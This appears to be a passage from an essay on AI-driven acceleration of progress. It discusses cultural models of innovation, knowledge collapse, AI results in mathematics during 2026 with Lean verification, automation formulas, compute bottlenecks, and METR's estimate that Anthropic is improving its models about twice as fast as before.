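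Some mathematicians also support the cultural view. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, argues that mathematicians should take communal pride in a good idea from a language model. In September 2026 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced that he and Levent Alpöge had shown that some equations of fluid flow can "blow up", or produce infinite values. Buckmaster gave considerable credit to earlier ideas by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which Guillen found validating. OpenAI announced a related result from its own model the next day. Buckmaster's credit to earlier work shows that such results depend on a shared stock of ideas, but human mathematicians depend on that stock too, so this dependence doesn't show that AI merely retrieves what others have found.

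Muthukrishna and Henrich think most human innovation comes from luck, small improvements and new combinations. If they are right, a machine that combines old ideas and tests the results does much of what human inventors do, which is a problem for anyone who uses the cultural view to argue against a takeoff. Shalizi and Farrell may be right about what language models are, but a takeoff forecast only requires that AI do the work.

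The cultural view would still limit the forecast if progress needed something that recombination and testing can't supply, such as new concepts or goals. One test would be to train a model only on text written before an important concept appeared and see whether the model could arrive at it. Without such a test, defenders can describe almost any discovery as a rearrangement of old culture.

### A nearly fixed stock

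The cultural view also suggests that AI should improve fairly steadily, without a leap like the one humans made, until AIs themselves add a significant part of what there is to learn. Language models have had an enormous record to learn from since the beginning, and that record doesn't grow much just because the models get better at using it. AI should therefore lack the feedback loop that early humans had between better learners and a growing stock of knowledge.

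Suppose that the record contains 100 units of knowledge and that people add 2 units a year. AI starts with none of this knowledge and each year gains half of what it still lacks from the record. It gains 50, 26, 14, 8 and 5 units in the first five years, and its gains keep falling towards 2, the rate at which people add. If AI then starts to add 18 units a year of its own to the record, its gains rise again, towards 20.

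By this argument, once AI catches up with humans, progress should slow down at the human frontier if AI can't add much, and speed up if it can.

One reason to expect a slowdown is that culture has adapted to learners. People could pass on only what others could understand, so the ideas that survived tend to be easy to learn and combine. An AI trained on them benefits from this selection, but ideas beyond the frontier of human knowledge haven't been through it. Another reason is that a correct idea can take a long time to prove its worth. Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the mathematician Terence Tao gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of the planets was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. An AI that kept only the ideas that immediately scored better would have rejected Copernicus's model.

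On the other hand, nobody can read more than a tiny part of the record, so it probably contains many useful combinations of ideas that no one has noticed. Even Farrell and colleagues suggest that large models could find patterns "invisible to any particular human". A model might also become so good at telling good ideas from bad ones that it could suddenly use much of what earlier models had read but barely benefited from. After a model has absorbed the existing record, tasks with checkable answers can provide new material to learn from.

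Some recent evidence comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 research papers by AI. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, considers AI "undeniably capable" of groundbreaking contributions across many areas of mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with progress stopping at the frontier. But Calegari also says the papers made very little progress on the general problems of the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures that connect number theory with other fields. We would expect roughly this pattern if AI first found whatever was within reach of existing methods.

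A single release shows how far AI had got, but not whether progress was speeding up. Later models' results on the problems this one missed will be better evidence. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, so even a clear acceleration there would be little evidence of one in medicine or management.

### When people rely on AI to learn

The fixed-stock argument assumes that people keep adding to the record at the usual rate. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI might lower that rate. It extends Henrich's model of toolkits, in which *a* is the copying loss and *b* is how much people's attempts vary.

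Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both copying loss and variation, because people who use it make fewer mistakes but produce more similar work. Some people use AI as a complement, asking for suggestions while doing most of the work themselves, and others use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the result. In one comparison, using AI as a complement cuts copying loss by 20% and variation by 5%, while using it as a substitute cuts both by half.

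The table gives the change in average skill per generation that Henrich's formula predicts from these figures for the earlier example, in which *a* is seven times *b*.

| Use of AI | 400 learners | 4,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43*b* | +1.87*b* |
| Complement | +0.64*b* | +2.83*b* |
| Substitute | −0.22*b* | +0.94*b* |

When AI complements human contributions, it speeds up progress and can save a skill that a small population would otherwise lose, but if it substitutes for them, it halves the rate of both progress and loss.

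Yet each person does better by using AI as a substitute. The typical learner falls short of the expert by 7*b* without AI, 5.6*b* with AI as a complement and 3.5*b* with AI as a substitute. Other people see who gets better results and copy them. When anyone in the simulation could copy anyone else's use of AI, substitution always took over. In a separate comparison, the population that used AI as a complement started out behind the one that used it as a substitute, but overtook it after 18 generations.

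Complement use could win if people belonged to separate groups and rarely copied outsiders, because this gave the groups that used it time to pull ahead. In one simulation, it won when 85% of people's contacts were within their own group. In a wider set of runs, it won only when that share was above 90%.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for Henrich's model or for how AI changes learning over many generations. They also hold the effects of AI fixed, although AI is likely to change a great deal in 18 generations, and they note that later systems might restore the lost variety. Another limit is that their AI never produces a good idea of its own. In Go, where programs do produce good ideas, professional play has become both less varied and better.

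### Knowledge collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues reach a more extreme result by asking why people make the effort to learn. Their model has four main assumptions.

1. A good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the case at hand. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary of the model, gives the example of investors, who need to understand stocks and bonds but also how much risk they themselves can tolerate. In the model, knowing the case is worthless without general knowledge.
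2. Effort produces both kinds of knowledge. People work to understand their own case, and ignore the small addition to general knowledge that they make for everyone else.
3. AI gives advice about the particular case. The better its advice, the less people gain from their own effort, so they learn less.
4. The world keeps changing, so general knowledge goes out of date unless people keep adding to it.

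Let *X* be the amount of general knowledge, measured by how precisely the community can estimate the facts that matter to everyone. If people's effort adds *E* and change in the world causes a loss of precision set by *D*, the amount in the next period, *X*′, is given by

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *E*) + *D*

Suppose *X* is 1 and *D* is 0.1. People then have to add about 0.11 per period to keep *X* at 1. If AI advice leads them to add only 0.05, *X* falls to 0.95. This loss of general knowledge makes effort less rewarding, so people try even less and *X* falls further.

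Whether this decline becomes a trap depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Suppose a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by *r*%. When *X* is small, the reward is proportional to the square root of *X*, so effort is proportional to *X*^(*r*/2). But keeping *X* constant requires effort proportional to *X*². If *r* is greater than 4, people's effort shrinks faster than the required effort as *X* falls. For example, if *r* is 6 and *X* falls to a quarter, the required effort falls to one sixteenth and the actual effort to one sixty-fourth.

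If *r* is below 4, more accurate AI advice lowers general knowledge, but there is no tipping point. If *r* is above 4, a community whose general knowledge falls below a certain level eventually loses all of it, and more accurate advice raises that level. Once the advice is accurate enough, every community ends up with no general knowledge, which makes even excellent advice about particular cases useless.

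In the model, people's welfare rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to a point and then falls. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a government might do best to keep the advice less accurate than it could be, if necessary after suppressing it completely while people rebuild their knowledge. Wider sharing of what people learn always helps in the model.

An *r* above 4 is a strong response, since a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by more than a third. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the real value, but they say that professional standards, such as required years of medical training, make effort respond less. They also cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These studies support the assumption that AI can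 reduce public contributions, but they don't show how much knowledge people have lost, because many of the missing questions may already have had answers.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical groups of people that don't overlap, and that including older people would change its main results. When an epidemic killed the older Polar Inuit, nobody left could make kayaks, which shows that older people matter but also that they preserve knowledge only if younger people learn it in time. If AI makes the young stop learning, older people may only delay the loss of knowledge.

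### If AI does the contributing

In the basic version of the collapse model, AI gives advice but never discovers anything. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period, as it can in games and formal proofs. General knowledge then never falls to zero. In the numerical example, even if people added nothing, *X* would stay at 1 if AI added 0.11 per period and would rise to 2 if AI added 0.5.

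Progress would be slowest if AI gave advice good enough to stop people from learning but couldn't replace what they would have discovered. Law and management may be more at risk than mathematics, because legal and management advice is easy to give and hard to check.

Letting AI collect everyone's knowledge is also risky. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that if such a system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data improves what people learn across a broad range of conditions. They also find that replacing several specialised systems with a single global one worsens learning on at least one subject.

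Some mathematicians think the loss would matter even if AI discovered more than people ever had. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, writes that the product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only by-products. Maggi (2026), in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*, fears a dark age in which scientific output rises spectacularly in the short term while independent human science declines.

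People have long relied on knowledge they didn't understand. The cooks who make bitter cassava safe can't explain every step, but they can carry out the steps and teach them to their children. If people left all the work to AI, they would lose the ability to do it as well as to explain it, and would depend on the machines to continue. They would also find it harder to notice when AI was wrong, so errors could spread through the shared stock of knowledge.

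In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes one way to keep people learning. Mathematicians have long rewarded new proofs because finding one usually required understanding, but AI can now produce proofs without giving anybody that understanding. Sanderson wants mathematicians to give similar credit for explanations of why an idea is a natural one to have. AI may learn to write good explanations too, but people would still have to read and understand them.

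## Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the first field in which AI supplies a large share of the important new results, so we can check how this has affected the pace of progress. In mid-2025, AI systems matched the world's best school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), their greatest successes were solutions to some of the hundreds of problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. By the end of November 2026, AI had helped solve two of the most famous problems in mathematics.

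The best count of the change is in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong. It found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved in the previous six months. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most solved in a single year was four.

At most 31 of the problems were therefore solved in those 34 years, or about 0.91 a year. Thirty-two in six months is a rate of 64 a year, at least 70 times the earlier average and 16 times the rate in the best earlier year.

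djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them, which measures fame more than importance. A problem gets many mentions if it belongs to a large field or if other theorems depend on it, and each one counts equally however hard it is. The ranking may also favour recent solutions. A problem that AI has just solved attracts new papers, while one solved in the 1990s may since have changed its name, as the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture did when it became the modularity theorem. These effects could exaggerate the contrast, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of 70.

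The count is a poor guide to the future rate of solutions. At 64 a year, the list's remaining open problems, at most 68, would run out in about a year, and the hardest would presumably be solved last. Some of the 32 may have long been solvable with existing methods, in which case the first capable AI cleared a backlog that later AIs won't have.

Other measures show a large change. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one of them by the start of 2026. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts two more in 2026. That is about 50 times the earlier rate, although three cases are too few for a precise figure. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance by having language models compare them two at a time. A single OpenAI release in October contained results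 on 90 of the 500. But language models may rank a problem higher because it appears often in their training data, which would also help them solve it.

### One jump or many

At the earlier rate of 0.91 problems a year, 32 problems would have taken 35 years. If they had all come from one advance, that advance would be a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale, which counts years of progress at the earlier rate.

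Each solution, though, equaled only about 1.1 years of earlier progress. Counted this way, there was no discontinuity, and the trend just became much steeper, as the land speed record did after the first jet-propelled car. The October release is harder to classify because one company published results on 372 problems on one day, nearly all from one model. If those included ten of djbinder's 32 problems, that release alone equaled 11 years of earlier progress. Whether it was a discontinuity therefore depends on whether we count the model or each of its proofs as the advance.

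Whether progress looks sudden also depends on what we measure. AI's mathematical ability advanced in stages, from Olympiad questions to Erdős problems to the Millennium problems. The number of famous problems solved hardly rose during the early stages, because the best mathematicians have already tried and failed to solve the famous open problems. An AI slightly worse than those mathematicians will solve almost none of these problems, but a small improvement that takes it past them may let it solve many. A fairly steady rise in ability can therefore produce a sudden rise in the number solved. Grace described this possibility in 2022, in a footnote about problems too hard for even the best mathematician.

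### Ten thousand agents and a disputed method

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. One of the Millennium problems is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can blow up, reaching infinite speed in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it.

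Tech Times UK reported in *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all worked the whole time, they put in 880,000 hours, which is 440 years of full-time work for one person and comparable to the effort of a large research programme.

Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about where the method came from. Buckmaster had announced a related result the day before with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. In the Live Science article *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his and Alpöge's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

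If Buckmaster is right, people chose the direction and the agents did the remaining work. Even a rumour that a method works is valuable in mathematics, because it helps others choose which of many long attempts to make. If OpenAI is right, its agents found the direction themselves, probably with help from published work such as that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Buckmaster credited. The timing doesn't show which account is right, since simultaneous discoveries are common.

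The outside force caused a second argument. The official problem statement allows such a force in a proof of blow-up, and Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger proof that needs no outside force. AI did much of the work on that proof too, but two specialists who already had a method directed it.

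### One prompt for each problem

OpenAI's next results took far less labour. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took about three hours of computing on average, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000.

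The model tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372, or 9%. OpenAI describes 63% of those 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, then each of the 372 cost about $1,100 to $11,000, including the cost of the failures. One result is that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that any two points exactly one unit apart have different colours.

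Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, though searching for them would be a low-effort way to settle conjectures. djbinder similarly found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

People gave the model little direction while it worked, but they had already found and stated the problems and supplied many of the methods. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. He found this trick, and two papers that use it, in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model itself identified that the trick applied and worked out everything that followed.

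Some of the new results also build on others. One famous problem is whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. The model's 62-page proof that no such algorithm exists uses two other new results from the same release, so the model was already adding to the body of knowledge it drew on.

These results count against Grace's argument that one mind somewhat better than a person would add almost nothing. A single agent, working for hours, solved problems that the whole profession had left open for years. One reply is that few people had worked hard on most of these problems, and that no human has read as much of the literature as the model has. Both points are probably true, but the second also helps explain why one contributor can be worth far more than another with access to the same literature. In mathematics, at least, a contributor's quality seems to matter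 a great deal, and running many copies of a good contributor multiplies the effect.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have long had a good estimate of how many there are below any number *x*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that implies this estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the primes, lie on the centre line of a certain strip.

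Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region of the strip. OpenAI's release included a proof that rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip and limits the error to roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10^16, the error is at most about 10^14, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10^8. The proof took more than the usual single prompt. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

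On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reports that contrast Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts. It quotes a number theorist who describes the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) relays Alpöge's own account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

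The literature, the expert and the AI all contributed a lot, and there is no good way to divide the credit because nobody ran the same search without Alpöge. But the contrast with October suggests that an expert's sense of direction still helped on the hardest problem, when hundreds of easier ones needed almost none.

### A library that machines can extend

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of code in the language Lean rather than an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. In Lean, every definition and step follows exact rules. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something it has already checked, so the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anybody understands it. Lean users build on Mathlib,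 a shared library of definitions and theorems.

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks.

1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and experts had examined the wording.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same result.
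3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

Experts can take years to read a long proof without AI. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page, human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, so AI is speeding up proof checking as well.

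The length of a Lean proof shows little about its depth. A week earlier, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) had pointed to a Lean library that confirms the Riemann hypothesis for zeros up to a height of 10^8. The library has 240 million lines, 14 times as many as Alpöge's proof, and took 240,000 hours of processor time. But it leaves out the infinitely many zeros above that height, and nobody had doubted the result it confirms.

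Lean matters to the cultural view of progress because it keeps mistakes out of the shared stock of knowledge. If each result has a 1% chance of being wrong, a chain of 100 dependent results has only a 37% chance of being sound. Lean brings that 1% close to zero, so machines can build very long chains without people checking each result. Only about 42% of the problems in OpenAI's release came with complete Lean proofs, and OpenAI soon withdrew three of the release's papers and repaired 14.

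AI is also putting older knowledge into this form. In September, Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents under one researcher had written in 11 days. In October, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its agents had done the same for the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The formalization took 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

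Mathematicians had worried that knowledge of the classification would die with the few specialists who understood it, much as the Polar Inuit lost the kayak. The Lean version preserves every step of the proof but not the specialists' sense of why it works, which a future mathematician would have to recover from the code.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. Certifying the Riemann hypothesis took only a day partly because experts had already agreed on its formal statement. Most problems don't have an agreed formal statement yet. Left to Solve, a site that offers open problems to AI agents, lists 57,410 but has only 1,939 in Lean. AI can translate the rest, but someone has to confirm that each translation is faithful, and that checking could become a bottleneck.

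### Proofs that nobody understands

Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of his proof. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that this version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. Terence Tao places the result at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean.

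Critics doubt that such results add much to human knowledge. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes up Tao's argument that a correct solution need not bring insight and might even hinder it. The paper also quotes the Declaration on Math and AI, a 2026 statement whose signatories see a "severe misalignment" between recent uses of AI in science and the methods that have traditionally driven progress.

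Anderson (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* that mathematicians usually gain insight by working through examples, guessing at intermediate results, finding out why the guesses are wrong and slowly arriving at the right definitions. Someone who pastes the problem into a chatbot skips this work. An open problem also gives people a reason to do the work, and much of that reason disappears once a machine has the answer. A proved theorem stays proved, as djbinder points out, whereas Go players can keep competing however strong the programs become.

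The example of Fermat's Last Theorem lends the critics some support. The theorem has hardly any uses, but the methods Andrew Wiles developed to prove it in the 1990s became central to number theory. If the useful part of a proof is usually its method, a proof is much less valuable when nobody can extract the method from it.

The other side can point out that people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Many papers in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their conclusions became theorems as soon as it was proved. Understanding can also come later. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expects that distilling the ideas in Alpöge's proof will take years. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he writes that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 results could do all sorts of new things with them. That is a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people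 are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well.

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replies by imagining G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent Hardy pages of strange formulas, mostly without proofs. The comparison is apt because others learned a great deal from working out why Ramanujan's formulas were true, although each of those formulas fitted on a line or two.

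How much people can absorb therefore depends on the result. If a specialist needs a month to understand one of OpenAI's manuscripts, all 722 would take about 60 years of work, which a profession of many thousands could easily manage. The Riemann proof in its present form is far beyond what they could absorb. But AI proofs can be readable. The LessWrong user Mo Putera notes that Jared Lichtman, an expert on one of the Erdős problems, judged GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to be from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary book of the most beautiful proofs. Putera adds that research also means inventing definitions and concepts, which a count of solved problems doesn't measure.

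If the aim of mathematics is human understanding, its pace has risen by much less than a factor of 70, because people read and think no faster than before. But a forecast about technology depends on whether people or AIs can use the results. An AI that applies a theorem correctly speeds up later work even if no person understands the proof.

### Why other fields may differ

A 70-fold speed-up would require AI to take over about 98.6% of the human time once needed to solve such problems, according to the formula for the automated share. A mathematician's work can be automated to that extent because it needs no laboratory and nearly all of it is thinking, reading and writing. In a field where people spend half their time on laboratory work, automating the other half would only double the pace.

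Some laboratory work is also hard to write down. Auffinger, a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to scientists in other fields, says in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that biologists' intuition for setting up an experiment "feels like witchcraft". A model trained on published papers has probably learned less of this intuition than of the number theorists' tricks, which appear in full in their proofs.

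Even experiments that run entirely on a computer can be difficult for AI when there is no proof to check. Geng and colleagues gave seven AI agents 26 unsolved or partly solved problems from six sciences, including neuroscience, astrophysics and plasma physics. The agents ran simulated experiments, proposed a mechanism to explain a puzzling observation and wrote a program to predict new data. AI judges then assessed whether the mechanism explained things experts considered important. The table gives the scores of the two best agents and the human scientists' existing work.

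| | Accuracy of predictions | Scientific insights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% |

The agents predicted almost as well as people but explained much less. On 15 of the 26 problems, Fable 5.1 proposed mechanisms that broke basic assumptions of the field, and Astra did so on 10. The researchers think the agents treated each task as data fitting and ran too few experiments to find the real mechanisms.

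The comparison favours the humans, because the experts based many of the questions on what human scientists had already discovered. Each agent also had only four hours and one graphics processor, while the human results came from whole research careers. With more time the agents might close much of the gap. But they did best on their predictions, the only part of the work where they had a clear score to aim at.

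Faster progress in mathematics may also take a long time to improve technology. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners perform constantly, but the gain is far too small for anyone to notice. Aaronson argues that mathematical progress eventually advances the rest of science and technology. In the past this has often taken decades, partly because engineers had to learn that the mathematics existed and find a use for it. AI could shorten those steps too, but the products would still need building and testing.

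## The automation of AI research

The forecast's feedback loop is shortest in AI research, because a discovery there can improve AI directly, and the better AI can then do more of the next round of research. A new theorem, by contrast, does little to improve the AI that found it.

To improve a language model, researchers think of a change to its design or training, write the code, test the change on a small model, interpret the results and decide whether to use it in the next large model. AI has been taking over this work, starting with the code. In 2026 an outside evaluator examined unusually closely how much this speeds up progress.

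### How a steady rise turns steep

By the earlier formula, work goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast when AI does a share *s* of it instantly. If that share rises from zero by ten percentage points a year, the pace doubles in five years, doubles again in another two and a half, and doubles a third time in 15 months. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the example of Kremer's population model, even though AI takes over the same amount of work every year. After three years the pace would be up by 43%, and someone extrapolating from that would hardly expect it to reach ten times the original after nine years.

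In practice AI takes some time too. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses a more general formula that the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for jobs divided among many processors. If AI does a share *s* of the job *N* times as fast as people, the whole job runs 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*N*) times as fast. If AI does 90% of the job ten times as fast as people, the whole job runs 5.3 times as fast. If AI does that 90% a hundred times as fast, the whole job runs only 9.2 times as fast, because people do the other 10% at their old speed.

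### The work left for people

Liang applies the formula to people who direct AI. The AI can guess what the person wants in a task's routine decisions, but the person has to specify the novel ones, check the work, correct mistakes and divide the task into pieces. In one simulation, a person spends 1.05 units of effort per decision if the AI can guess nothing, 0.15 if it can guess 90% of what the person wants, and 0.06 if it can guess 99%. The effort never falls below 0.05, the amount Liang assumes checking takes.

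In this model, a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort as long as the AI needs any direction or checking. Once the AI needs none, the effort drops suddenly and no longer grows with the task. Liang calls this jump at the end of a gradual process the prediction most likely to be wrong, partly because it assumes that the AI learns nothing during a task. An AI that does learn might need help with the first decision, have a one-half chance of needing it with the second, a one-third chance with the third, and so on. On average, a task of 1,000 decisions would then need help about 7 times, and one of a million only about 14 times.

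Checking AI's work may be harder to automate. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Notes* that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests. Later models are better, but someone still has to measure the improvement.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, builds the same idea into models of growth. It treats production as a set of tasks in which a lot of one can't make up for too little of another. Automation makes some tasks cheap, and growth then depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve. This could explain why machines have taken over so much farm and factory work without making rich economies grow ever faster. In AI research, a company with unlimited free code might still be short of good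 ideas or chips.

How much a weak link holds back the rest is an empirical matter. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. If half of their work had been something other than coding, and every piece of code had required a fixed amount of that other work, their code output could at most have doubled. Either the other work sped up too, or people found uses for more code per idea. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise means coding agents alone more than doubled what each researcher achieved. That estimate would be too high if much of the extra code tests ideas that nobody previously thought worth testing.

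### Chips for experiments

Many ideas for improving AI don't work, and researchers usually have to train a model to find out which ones do. This takes computing power, or compute, and having ten times as much research labour doesn't give a company ten times as much compute.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The table shows how many times faster software would improve under this formula, and under each of three other assumptions, if research labour increased and compute stayed the same.

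| Role of compute | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Compute doesn't matter | 10 | 100 |
| Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| Waiting for experiments takes a fixed 45% of the original time | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Compute is already the only limit | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, clever researchers can always get more out of the same chips, for example by running smaller experiments or dropping bad ideas sooner. In the third row, there is a ceiling on how much they can get, and ten times the labour takes them almost all the way to it. A company in the third row would look much like one in the second until its speed had doubled, after which its speed would level off.

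### When the loop speeds itself up

Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how fast the remaining improvements get harder to find. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a common test based on *r*, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If *r* is 1, doubling research effort doubles efficiency, so software needs half as much compute for the same result.

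If AI does as much research as everyone did before it, the total doubles. Doubling it again will take twice as much work.

- If *r* is 2, efficiency has quadrupled. Four times as many AI researchers do twice as much work, so the next doubling takes half as long.
- If *r* is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much work in the same time.
- If *r* is 0.5, efficiency has risen by only 41%, and the next doubling takes 41% longer.

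The loop therefore speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1. This is equivalent to the earlier condition for explosive growth. With a fixed number of computers, *r* equals *p*/(1 − *q*). The earlier estimates for AI software give *r* = 1.39, or at most 0.99 on Ord's assumption that *p* is no more than 1.

Davidson also mentions rumours that AI companies improve their algorithms' efficiency tenfold a year. If the rumours are true, *r* is above 1 unless research effort is also growing at least tenfold a year. But companies were buying more chips during the period these figures describe, which could make *r* look too high for two reasons.

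Estimates of software progress can be too high because some improvements help large models more than small ones. Davidson imagines a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in small models and 4 times as efficient in large ones. A company that discovers the method and then builds much larger models will credit the method with the whole fourfold gain. In a loop that ran on software alone, the models would stay about the same size and the gain would be smaller. Davidson thinks the bias is slight, because companies probably measure progress every few months and their models don't grow very much in that time. But even a slight bias could matter. In another invented example, the gain is 3.3-fold by the usual measure and 2.5-fold with compute held constant, and a correction of that size would lower an *r* of 1.39 to about 1.06.

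The other problem is that a software loop increases labour but not chips. If research effort includes both, as in Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone counts as only 0.55 of a doubling of effort, which reduces an *r* of 1.39 to 0.76. The loop would then slow down unless each doubling of software efficiency brought more than about 2.5 times as much useful research labour. It might, because better AI can produce better ideas as well as run in more copies. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed to determine *r*.

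### METR at Anthropic

The best evidence about the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives many of the details. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and examined test scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. The only compensation METR took from Anthropic was free use of its models.

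METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved before and after October 2025, mainly using an index that combines many tests into one score. Since that month, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

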